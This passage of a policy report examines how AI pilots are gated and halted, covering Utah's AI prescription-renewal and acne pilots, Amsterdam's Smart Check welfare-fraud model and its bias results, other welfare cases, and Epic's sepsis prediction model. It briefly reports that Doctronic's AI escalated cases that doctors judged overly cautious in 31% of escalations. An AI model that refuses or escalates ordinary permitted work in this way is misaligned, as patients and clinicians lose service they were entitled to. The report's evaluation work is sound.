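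The agreement also has no clause on what follows a failed benchmark. The closest provision lets the AI office ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations. If Doctronic cannot produce an adequate plan, the agreement "shall be nullified" and the Division can enforce the law as usual. But the agreement explicitly requires Doctronic to report its benchmark results, so if it reported on time that doctors had agreed with the AI in only 80% of cases, it would not clearly have broken any obligation.

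The state also has a stronger power, because either side may terminate the agreement "at any time, and for any reason". This lets the AI office act on a suspicion without proving a breach. However, no finding obliges the office to terminate, so the power is not a halt criterion. The people who approved the pilot would have to decide, under whatever pressure they faced at the time, that the results were bad enough to end it. Stopping would be easy in practice, because patients could go back to having their own doctors renew their prescriptions, but the agreement does not provide for rechecking renewals that the AI has already issued.

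### 250 patients or 250 per group?

The original agreement required review for the first 250 patients in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, an amendment has since changed this first gate so that each group of medications advances separately once patients have filled 250 prescriptions within it. The office must also approve each move to phase two. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* describes doctors reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which matches the amended per-group figure but not the original agreement.

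The amendment is an improvement. The original 250 cases averaged fewer than two for each of the 192 drugs, and enough blood-pressure renewals could have ended advance review for blood thinners. The original list sorts the drugs into nine classes. If the groups follow those classes, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. Rarely used groups may stay in phase one for a long time, which is reasonable when there is little evidence about them.

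The unit being counted has also changed from patients to prescriptions. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. Fewer than 250 people could therefore account for a group's 250 prescriptions. If the AI got one patient's medical history wrong, it could repeat the error on each of their drugs.

### Legion's numerical gates

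Utah signed its agreement with Legion in mid-March 2026. The AI may renew common antidepressants and related drugs such as sertraline, fluoxetine and buspirone, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). The agreement excludes antipsychotics, lithium, benzodiazepines and any drug that needs new blood tests or heart monitoring for a safe renewal. Patients must be stable and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, as PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports.

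The AI must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. The state's summary describes this handover as immediate, but TechRepublic reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours", which could mean three working days if only office hours count. The agreement should state clearly which time limit applies to a suicidal patient.

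Legion's gates are much clearer, because Legion, the state and outsiders can all tell from the same figures whether the system has passed. A system below the standard could still pass by luck.

If Legion misses the first threshold, it cannot move to phase two, and doctors continue to approve each renewal before it goes out. Missing the second threshold is more serious because the AI's renewals are by then going straight to pharmacies. Returning to phase one would be safer than leaving patients exposed to a system that had just failed its test. In its summary of the agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does not mention a return to phase one or a limit on the number of attempts.

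### Doctronic's first five months

The state published Doctronic's first five months of results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, either the first or the second doctor found the renewal appropriate on the information the AI had collected.

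The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

Whether Doctronic would have come close to passing Legion's first gate depends on what counts as agreement:

| Definition of agreement | Doctronic's rate | Expected disagreements in 250 cases |
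|---|---|---|
| First doctor accepts a recommended renewal | 91% | 22 or 23 |
| Either doctor accepts a recommended renewal | 97% | 7 or 8 |
| First doctor agrees with the AI's decision, including decisions to escalate | 85% | 38 |

Legion's gate allows four. Doctronic would have almost no chance of passing under the first and third definitions, and would need luck to pass under the second.

Legion could score higher because its cases are easier, not because its AI is better. Doctronic's list includes many drugs for which a careful doctor would want a recent blood test, and Legion's agreement excludes such drugs. Asking for more information is also a milder disagreement than judging that the patient should stop the drug.

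The 97% figure needs particular caution because the second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, which could raise the score but never lower it. A fairer method would also give the second doctor a random sample of the renewals the first had accepted. The most worrying cases are the remaining 3%, in which neither doctor was satisfied with the information the AI had gathered.

The same figures suggest that Legion's threshold may be stricter than it looks. In about 6% of the recommended renewals, the second doctor accepted what the first had questioned, so Doctronic's doctors would have agreed with one another in at most 94% of cases. If Legion's reviewers differ as much, even a faultless AI could fail a 98% gate. The agreement rate needs a written rule for settling such differences, and the company should not be able to choose it after seeing the results.

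A concordance gate can also reward excessive caution. If only recommended renewals count, a company can improve its score by having the AI escalate every difficult case, which is safe but saves little work. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The AI office called the overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to see less of it. If Doctronic does loosen the system, the results from the first five months will be for an earlier version, and the count towards the 250 should start again.

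### Why agreement with the company's doctors is weak evidence

The doctors who produced these figures work for Doctronic, which has an interest in the result because it cannot expand the service unless they agree with its AI often enough. They may well have been honest and careful, and they questioned one renewal in eleven, so they were not approving everything automatically. The state has begun an independent review.

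A larger problem is that the doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention failing kidneys, the AI and the doctor could agree on a dangerous renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' existing health records, and compares the advantages with what doctors normally know when they renew a prescription. That is the right comparison for deciding whether the AI is worse than ordinary care, but it does not make concordance better at detecting errors caused by missing information.

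Even perfect agreement would show only that the AI makes the same decisions as the reviewing doctors. Doctronic's proposal notes that doctors often renew long-term prescriptions with little or no patient contact, so an AI that matches them may repeat their mistakes. In a trial in Nairobi, experts rated clinicians' decisions more highly when the clinicians had AI advice, but the trial could not confirm that patients did better.

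To learn about outcomes, Utah would need to follow patients after the renewal. It could count how many ran out of medicine, had side effects or went to hospital within 90 days, and compare the results with those of similar patients who renewed through their own doctors. Random assignment would give the best comparison. Data from even a few hundred patients might show whether people get their medicine sooner, which is the main benefit Doctronic promises.

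Three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most outcome measures for later phases. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement between its AI and its doctors as none, minor, or minor to moderate. An outside team that tried to break the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

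### The medical board calls for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor reassesses the dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the medicine still works. Without this reassessment, they warned, patients may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years", according to News From The States. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

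The state refused the next day. Its main reason, given in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), was that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The directors of the Division and the AI office therefore believed the pilot was operating safely and at the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI had to ask about side effects and interactions, and that the state could cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met". They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and criticised it for acting outside a public meeting.

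Review by a doctor was a good reason not to stop phase one at once, but it did little to address the board's concern about later renewals, which would go out before a doctor had seen them. The promise to enforce safety benchmarks was also weaker than it sounded, because the agreement set no values for them. The state could have kept phase one running and published a minimum agreement rate for entering phase two. This would have addressed much of the objection without interrupting anyone's medication.

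Relations have since improved. The board has set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the AI office and now receives proposals for new clinical pilots before they are approved. The AI office has publicly acknowledged that the board raised concerns about supervision, and describes the exchange as a useful part of the arrangement.

Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget quotes, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if a prescribing error injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes after approval that get less scrutiny than the original system did. Pavelle has told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic hopes to add diabetes and weight-loss drugs once it has proved the system safe. A new drug group should have to start again in phase one, as the amended rule presumably requires.

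### New pilots and outside evaluators

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, Nolla Health will diagnose and treat mild acne, and Expect Fitness will provide assessments and exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually operate without a human reviewing each case first.

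Nolla's AI goes further than the renewal systems because it can start a treatment. The state limits it to prescribing creams and gels to adults, and excludes severe acne and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. Nolla can apply for lighter review after hundreds of cases with at least 95% concordance and no missed "hard stops" (cases the AI should have blocked or escalated). The 95% threshold is lower than Legion's even though Nolla's task is riskier, but the state allows no missed hard stops, which are the errors most likely to hurt someone.

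The acne and pelvic floor pilots also have an explicit halt criterion, which the Doctronic agreement lacks. A critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours. Any of these also immediately pauses the AI's independent work and returns every case to human review. The companies will need enough doctors on call to take over at any time, including after months in which those doctors have checked only a sample of cases.

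The contract terms have changed too. Doctronic's 12 months began when the parties signed, so more than two months passed before the service opened. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts Nolla's 12 months at launch and bars its terms of service from disclaiming liability for harm. But the state has given up some control over the safety plan. It could amend Doctronic's with the written approval of the AI office's director, whereas an amendment to Nolla's also needs the company's signature. The state would therefore have to threaten to end the agreement to tighten one of Nolla's gates against the company's wishes.

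The Utah Department of Commerce announced partnerships with third-party evaluators alongside the new pilots. Auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine records of the AI's decisions, try to break its safeguards and vet new proposals. Using outside evaluators addresses the most obvious weakness in Doctronic's results, which is that they came from its own doctors. The evaluators may learn less about what happens to patients, because the companies must remove identifying details before sharing individual records, which makes it hard to match a renewal to a later hospital visit.

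The pilots had reached these points by early December 2026:

| Pilot | Condition for ending advance review | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals of about 190 drugs | 250 prescriptions in a medication group and the state's approval | Phase one in the latest published results; first term ended in October |
| Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | More than 98% agreement in 250 requests | Agreement signed in March; not yet started |
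| August AI, renewals | Benchmarks in its agreement | Approved in October |
| Nolla Health, acne treatment | At least 95% concordance and no missed hard stops | Approved in October |
| Expect Fitness, pelvic floor therapy | Staged review by clinicians | Approved in October |

Doctronic needs an extension to continue beyond its first term, and the AI office stressed in its October FAQ that this would not be automatic. Legion has moved more slowly. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported on December 2 that the company still planned to begin its pilot this year. More than eight months after the signing, no cases had yet gone through Legion's 98% gate.

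## Welfare pilots ended before full use: Amsterdam and others

In 2023 Amsterdam let an AI system called Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) select which applicants for social assistance to investigate. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The city then dropped the system because it could not rule out discrimination.

### What Smart Check did

Amsterdam's caseworkers read every application and send the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. Applicants under investigation may wait longer for their money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures cited in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

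Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over caseworkers' first selection of people to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model used 15 data points, including an applicant's earlier benefits, total assets and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each data point affects the score.

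*Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the public Algorithm Register of government algorithms, describes three steps that staff took after an application was flagged. One investigator checked whether the flag was justified, a second carried out the investigation, and someone from the benefits department decided the application.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, called for the city to abandon the experiment. It argued that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables in response to the criticism, but went ahead with the experiment.

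### How the city measured and reduced bias

A model can look fair or unfair depending on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a reanalysis by investigative journalists, gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
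| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

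No useful model can satisfy all four measures if the share of applications that merit investigation differs between the groups. The figures imply that staff judged 47% of the Dutch test cases and 60% of the non-Dutch ones to merit investigation. A new model that wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group would meet the city's standard exactly. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, it would wrongly flag 28% of the Dutch and 37% of the non-Dutch.

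The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

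The city also measured the caseworkers' bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link the model had learned between a migration background and a suspicious application, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

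The correction covered only nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and full-time parents' existing disadvantage relative to other applicants grew.

### The pilot on live applications

Accounts of the pilot's dates differ, but all place it between April and August 2023. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists four goals: detect unlawful applications more effectively, reduce the proportion of false positives, reduce bias, and make the process more transparent. None had a numerical target. The project team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, but nobody seems to have defined how large a gap would count as failure.

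The pilot's design made its results harder to judge. Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could not compare the two. The Pulitzer Center instead describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model. The Algorithm Register fits the Lighthouse account better, since it describes an investigator checking applications after the model has labelled them. The city could have made the comparison possible by letting caseworkers select from a random half of the applications.

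Lighthouse Reports and the city of Amsterdam disagree about how well the model performed. According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and the share that proved justified barely changed. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives.

Both could be right if the city meant the proportion of false positives. Suppose caseworkers would have selected 100 people for investigation, 52 of them needlessly, and the model selected 150, 75 of them needlessly. The proportion would fall from 52% to 50%, but 23 more people would be investigated needlessly. That would be a failure, because the city had set out to investigate fewer people.

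The bias also changed direction:

| Applicants more often wrongly flagged | Original model, in testing | Corrected model, in testing | Corrected model, in the pilot | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Almost no gap | Dutch | Dutch |
| By sex | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% | Women |
| By parenthood | Parents | Parents, by more than before | Parents | Not reported |

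The city had not looked at parenthood in its own bias analysis, so the last row comes from the journalists' work.

### Why the bias changed direction

Some of the trouble came from the training data. More than half of the past investigations in it carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such a sample will overestimate the risk in ordinary applications. If 7% of live applications merited investigation, and the scores were accurate for a sample in which half did, the true odds at the cutoff of 0.56 would be

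(0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) ÷ (0.50/0.50) = 0.096

This is a probability of about 9%, so the city would have been investigating people whose applications were very probably fine. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low, and notes that raising it would have been easy.

A low threshold explains the extra investigations but not the reversal of the bias, for which Lighthouse Reports offers no firm cause. The table of fairness measures suggests one. In the original model, a flag on a Dutch applicant was already more likely to be wrong than a flag on a non-Dutch one. Non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often overall only because the model flagged so many more of them. If it had flagged 40% of each group, and each group's flags had been wrong as often as before, it would have wrongly flagged 16% of the Dutch and 13% of the non-Dutch. The correction made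 the model less likely to flag people with a migration background, which moved it towards the point where Dutch applicants would be wrongly flagged more often. A different mix of applicants in 2023 could then have pushed it past that point.

Chance is another possible explanation, especially for the gap between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men. A model that treated both equally would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The 22% gap would be statistically significant at the usual threshold only if the model had wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of the men. The journalists' figures are also somewhat uncertain, because privacy law obliged the city to run their tests for them and the city could not fully reproduce its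 earlier results.

The city's evaluators called their bias analysis inconclusive, which seems more accurate than "fair" or "biased". They would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many as the pilot covered, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

### Who stopped it and why

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project. He argued that it inevitably risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown a need great enough to justify that risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The council reviewed the final evaluation and, on April 17, 2024, agreed with his decision.

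The alderman ended the pilot because, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city could not meet the condition of preventing unintended discrimination "with certainty". No pilot, however large, could have met that condition, because a larger sample only narrows the range of plausible gaps between groups. A workable halt criterion would have specified the largest gap the city would accept and how confident it needed to be that the true gap was smaller.

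The regional audit office had raised this point in October 2023, when it advised the city executive to discuss with the council how much certainty about bias the city should and could aim for. The executive accepted the advice in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter about the city's algorithms in general, and promised proposals for the first half of 2024. This means the executive stopped Smart Check before it had settled what standard such a system should meet.

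Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. At the pilot's pace of roughly 400 applications a month, another year would have brought the total to about 6,400, enough to detect the gap between men and women, but the count would have had to start over after each substantial refinement.

The evaluation gave the city a reason to stop, but the decision was political. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that turned out to contain enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes officials ending the project as political pressure grew. Because the analysis was inconclusive, an alderman with more at stake in the project could have used it to justify continuing.

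The city told the journalists that it had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The first figure is uncertain because existing teams did the work alongside other tasks. Council members never learned the exact cost. They first heard about the pilot in March 2023, the month the city had originally planned to start it, and the Green councillor Elisabeth IJmker felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked. The spending was small compared with the projected savings, but IJmker and a colleague thought it might have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

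### Did the pilot succeed by failing?

On one reading, the pilot served its purpose. The city tried the system on a limited number of people, found that it fell short and withdrew it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly labelled fraudsters before the government acted. De Koning said the city had wanted to "see if it was going to work", not to continue no matter what.

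The reanalysis supports the decision to stop the pilot, more on grounds of effectiveness than bias. If a system leads to more investigations but doesn't find errors in a clearly larger share of them, wider use is not justified, even if the system treats every group alike.

But the city could have found this out without exposing applicants, by first running the corrected model in a silent trial. Counting flags doesn't require investigations or waiting for outcomes. If the model flagged 15% of applications and caseworkers 7%, the team would have counted about 60 flags from the model and 28 from caseworkers in a single month. It could then have raised the threshold before anyone received a visit. Measuring wrong flags would have taken longer, but the earlier test had already shown that experts could recheck files without consequences for applicants.

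De Zwart and the Participation Council concluded instead that the city should never have tried the system on claimants. De Zwart warned before the pilot that correcting for nationality would not protect people who belong to several groups at once, such as women with a migration background. The journalists' finding that the correction made things worse for parents supports his warning. A pilot of this size was also unlikely to detect such problems. If mothers with a migration background made up 5% of applicants, only 80 of them took part, and a wrongful flag rate of 10% would have affected eight of them.

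Amnesty International wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and wants public bodies to stop using them without waiting for one (Van Trigt, 2026). The strongest argument for this position in Amsterdam is the low rate of fraud. If 3% of applications are fraudulent and a system flags 10% of them all, at least 70% of the flagged applications will involve no fraud, however good the model is. Some of those will contain honest mistakes worth correcting, but a letter can often do that without a home visit.

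The conflict between fairness measures arises however people are selected, including by caseworkers, so it is not a reason to object to AI in particular. The reanalysis also cannot settle whether a city may profile applicants at all. Whether past applicants' behaviour is a legitimate basis for suspecting new ones is a question of values, and a lower error rate would not have changed de Zwart's mind.

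A third group thinks the city held the model to a standard its own staff did not meet. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that by stopping the pilot, the city also chose to return to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

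The pilot's results partly support this objection. The corrected model was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers were, and without a comparison group nobody could say whose bias was worse. In its letter to the auditors, the city executive had agreed that bias is at least as hard to detect in human decisions as in an algorithm. Yet only the algorithm had to be shown with certainty to be unbiased. As of mid-2025, the city had postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process several times.

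Holding Smart Check to the same standard as the caseworkers would still not have justified keeping it. A replacement has to be enough better than the existing process to justify its cost and risk, and the pilot did not show that Smart Check was. The double standard is a better reason to examine the caseworkers than to keep the model. When asked about discrimination in the existing system, Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said her group had always called it discriminatory.

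De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to social assistance but have not applied. It would raise some of the same privacy questions, but it would be a much safer first project because a false positive would usually lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, also thought in hindsight that it was perhaps unfortunate to have started with one of the most complicated uses.

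### Rotterdam's untested model

Rotterdam used a welfare risk model without tests like Amsterdam's. From 2017 to 2021, the city scored people already on welfare and investigated those with the highest scores, according to *rotterdam risk score*. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. When the journalists obtained the model and its training data, they found that it appeared to discriminate by gender and by skill in Dutch, which can stand in for ethnicity.

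*Gekleurde technologie*, a report by Rotterdam's audit office (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), found that the city had not properly organised responsibility for the algorithm. Nobody could trace how officials had settled the ethical questions, and the people the city called in could not see what part the algorithm had played. The auditors also warned that a proxy variable for low literacy might bias the results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this.

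The Amsterdam and Rotterdam models both learned from past investigations and showed signs of bias. But Amsterdam had set out to look for bias and ended its pilot within months, while Rotterdam used its model for about four years. Amsterdam's tests did not produce a fair model, but they gave its politicians evidence to act on before the system was in routine use.

### Dropped prototypes in the UK

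The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most of the country's benefits, ended several AI projects at an earlier stage, as prototypes. In January 2025 the Guardian reported, from documents released under freedom of information law, that the department had dropped at least six. They included A-cubed, which was meant to help staff steer job seekers into work, and Aigent, which was meant to speed up disability payments.

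Officials described "frustrations and false starts" and said it was hard to make AI systems scalable, reliable and thoroughly tested. This suggests that the projects ended because of evaluation, in a broad sense. No court or public campaign forced the department to end them. But the account gives no error rates or preset thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether a prototype made bad recommendations, cost too much or lost its sponsor. It is sensible to drop a weak prototype early, before much money is spent on it. Publishing the reason would also save other agencies from repeating the attempt.

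### Austria's legal fight over scoring job seekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, commissioned a model that sorted job seekers by their chances of finding work. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) describes how the model used attributes such as age, gender and education to place people in three main categories: high, medium and low. Being a woman or having a foreign nationality could lower a person's score. The AMS planned to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group, so someone with a low score could miss out on a training place.

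The objection to the Austrian plan was largely about who should get help, which an agency has to decide even when a model's forecasts are accurate. Supporters could answer that the model only reflected how employers behave, and that if employers hire fewer women, a model that ignored gender would predict less accurately. But an agency could use the same low score as a reason to offer more training.

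The AMS piloted the model briefly in autumn 2018 but never used it in live operation. In August 2020, a few months before the planned national launch, Austria's data protection authority prohibited its use from January 2021. The authority found that the AMS lacked a sufficient legal basis for this kind of profiling. It also doubted that advisers would remain independent of the score, although the AMS insisted that they would make the final decision.

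The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. The authority appealed, and in December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back. By then the EU's highest court had ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. The Austrian dispute therefore depended on how much weight advisers would give the score in practice.

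The authority banned this system on legal grounds, so better accuracy would not have removed the objection. Development had begun in 2015, about five years before the ban. An agency can check whether it has the legal power to profile people before it builds anything, which makes this one of the easiest conditions to set at the first gate. The question about advisers is harder to answer in advance, but a supervised pilot could have measured how often they departed from the score and whether they did so less often as their workload grew.

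## Which signals have revealed trouble in systems already in use

Amsterdam's pilot had a team to look for faults. Once a system is in routine use, such a team has usually moved on, and the agency relies on its records, staff and clients to reveal problems. The best-documented example of trouble in a system already in use is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when a score reaches the hospital's threshold.

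### Accuracy against later outcomes

The most direct check compares a system's output with what later happened. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this for a sepsis prediction model, using 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.50 expected from random guessing. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

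Only 843 of the flagged stays, or 12%, involved sepsis. In all but 183 of those, doctors gave antibiotics promptly anyway. Staff therefore had to deal with alerts in about 38 stays for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

Such figures depend on how the evaluator defines the outcome. Epic reported better accuracy, but it had identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers calls that definition imprecise but accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

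An alert can count as correct even if it arrives after a doctor has already ordered tests. When researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, Epic's sepsis model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that in two county emergency departments in Houston, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

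The Michigan results appeared in 2021, three years after the model's release. Much of that delay was avoidable. Michigan had about 240 sepsis cases a month, so two months of records would have been enough to show that the model was missing most of the cases.

### How the Epic model has changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of a regression formula, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, with the old version running silently for comparison. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

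The researchers then set the threshold at each site so that the new version would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Score that triggers an alert | AUROC | Flagged visits with sepsis | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
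| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold, so each hospital has to choose a threshold from its own data. The model's score is also unreliable in the first hour of a visit unless it has a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour without a blood count, and the researchers left them out of the results.

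Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the new version had an AUROC of 0.86 when counted by hospital stay, but 0.62 when counted by individual prediction, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. Counted by prediction, it also produced about 24 false alerts for every true one.

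By August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Publishing those results had evidently not been enough to make them switch.

### Gaps between groups

An agency can calculate any of these figures separately for each group it serves. Group figures take at least as long to arrive as the overall accuracy figure, and longer for small groups. Wong and colleagues compared the new sepsis model's accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major difference beyond that.

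This is reassuring, but the audit had two limits. First, MetroHealth recorded only 30 sepsis cases among Asian patients, so if the model caught 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way. Second, the researchers could count a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If doctors tend to overlook sepsis in some group, those cases would not appear among the model's misses.

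Gaps between sites can be easier to find. The original model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. An average across all hospitals would have hidden that the model was least reliable where patients were sickest. A welfare ministry could compare its offices in the same way without collecting sensitive data about claimants.

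### Staff who ignore or override the output

Most systems log whether staff act on a recommendation, so this signal takes little work to collect and is available within days. *Alert to Action* reports that staff at 14 Ochsner Health hospitals acted on an average of 8.7% of sepsis alerts in March 2022 and 12.2% in September. The September rate put Ochsner in the top tenth of Epic's customers, even though its staff took no action on about seven in eight alerts.

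A hospital cannot tell from a log whether staff were right to ignore an alert. If only 12% of flagged patients have sepsis, as at Michigan, nurses who act on 12% of alerts could be picking out exactly the right patients or responding almost at random. To find out, the hospital has to review a sample of the ignored alerts, much as reviewers did in the Nairobi trial.

A sudden change in how often staff override the system is more informative than the level of the override rate. A rise may mean the system has got worse, and a fall may mean staff have stopped checking it.

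### Alert volume

The number of alerts is available the same day and requires no knowledge of outcomes. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses reported too many of them, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later measured what had happened at Michigan and three other health systems:

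| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week later | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks later | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks later | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks later | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

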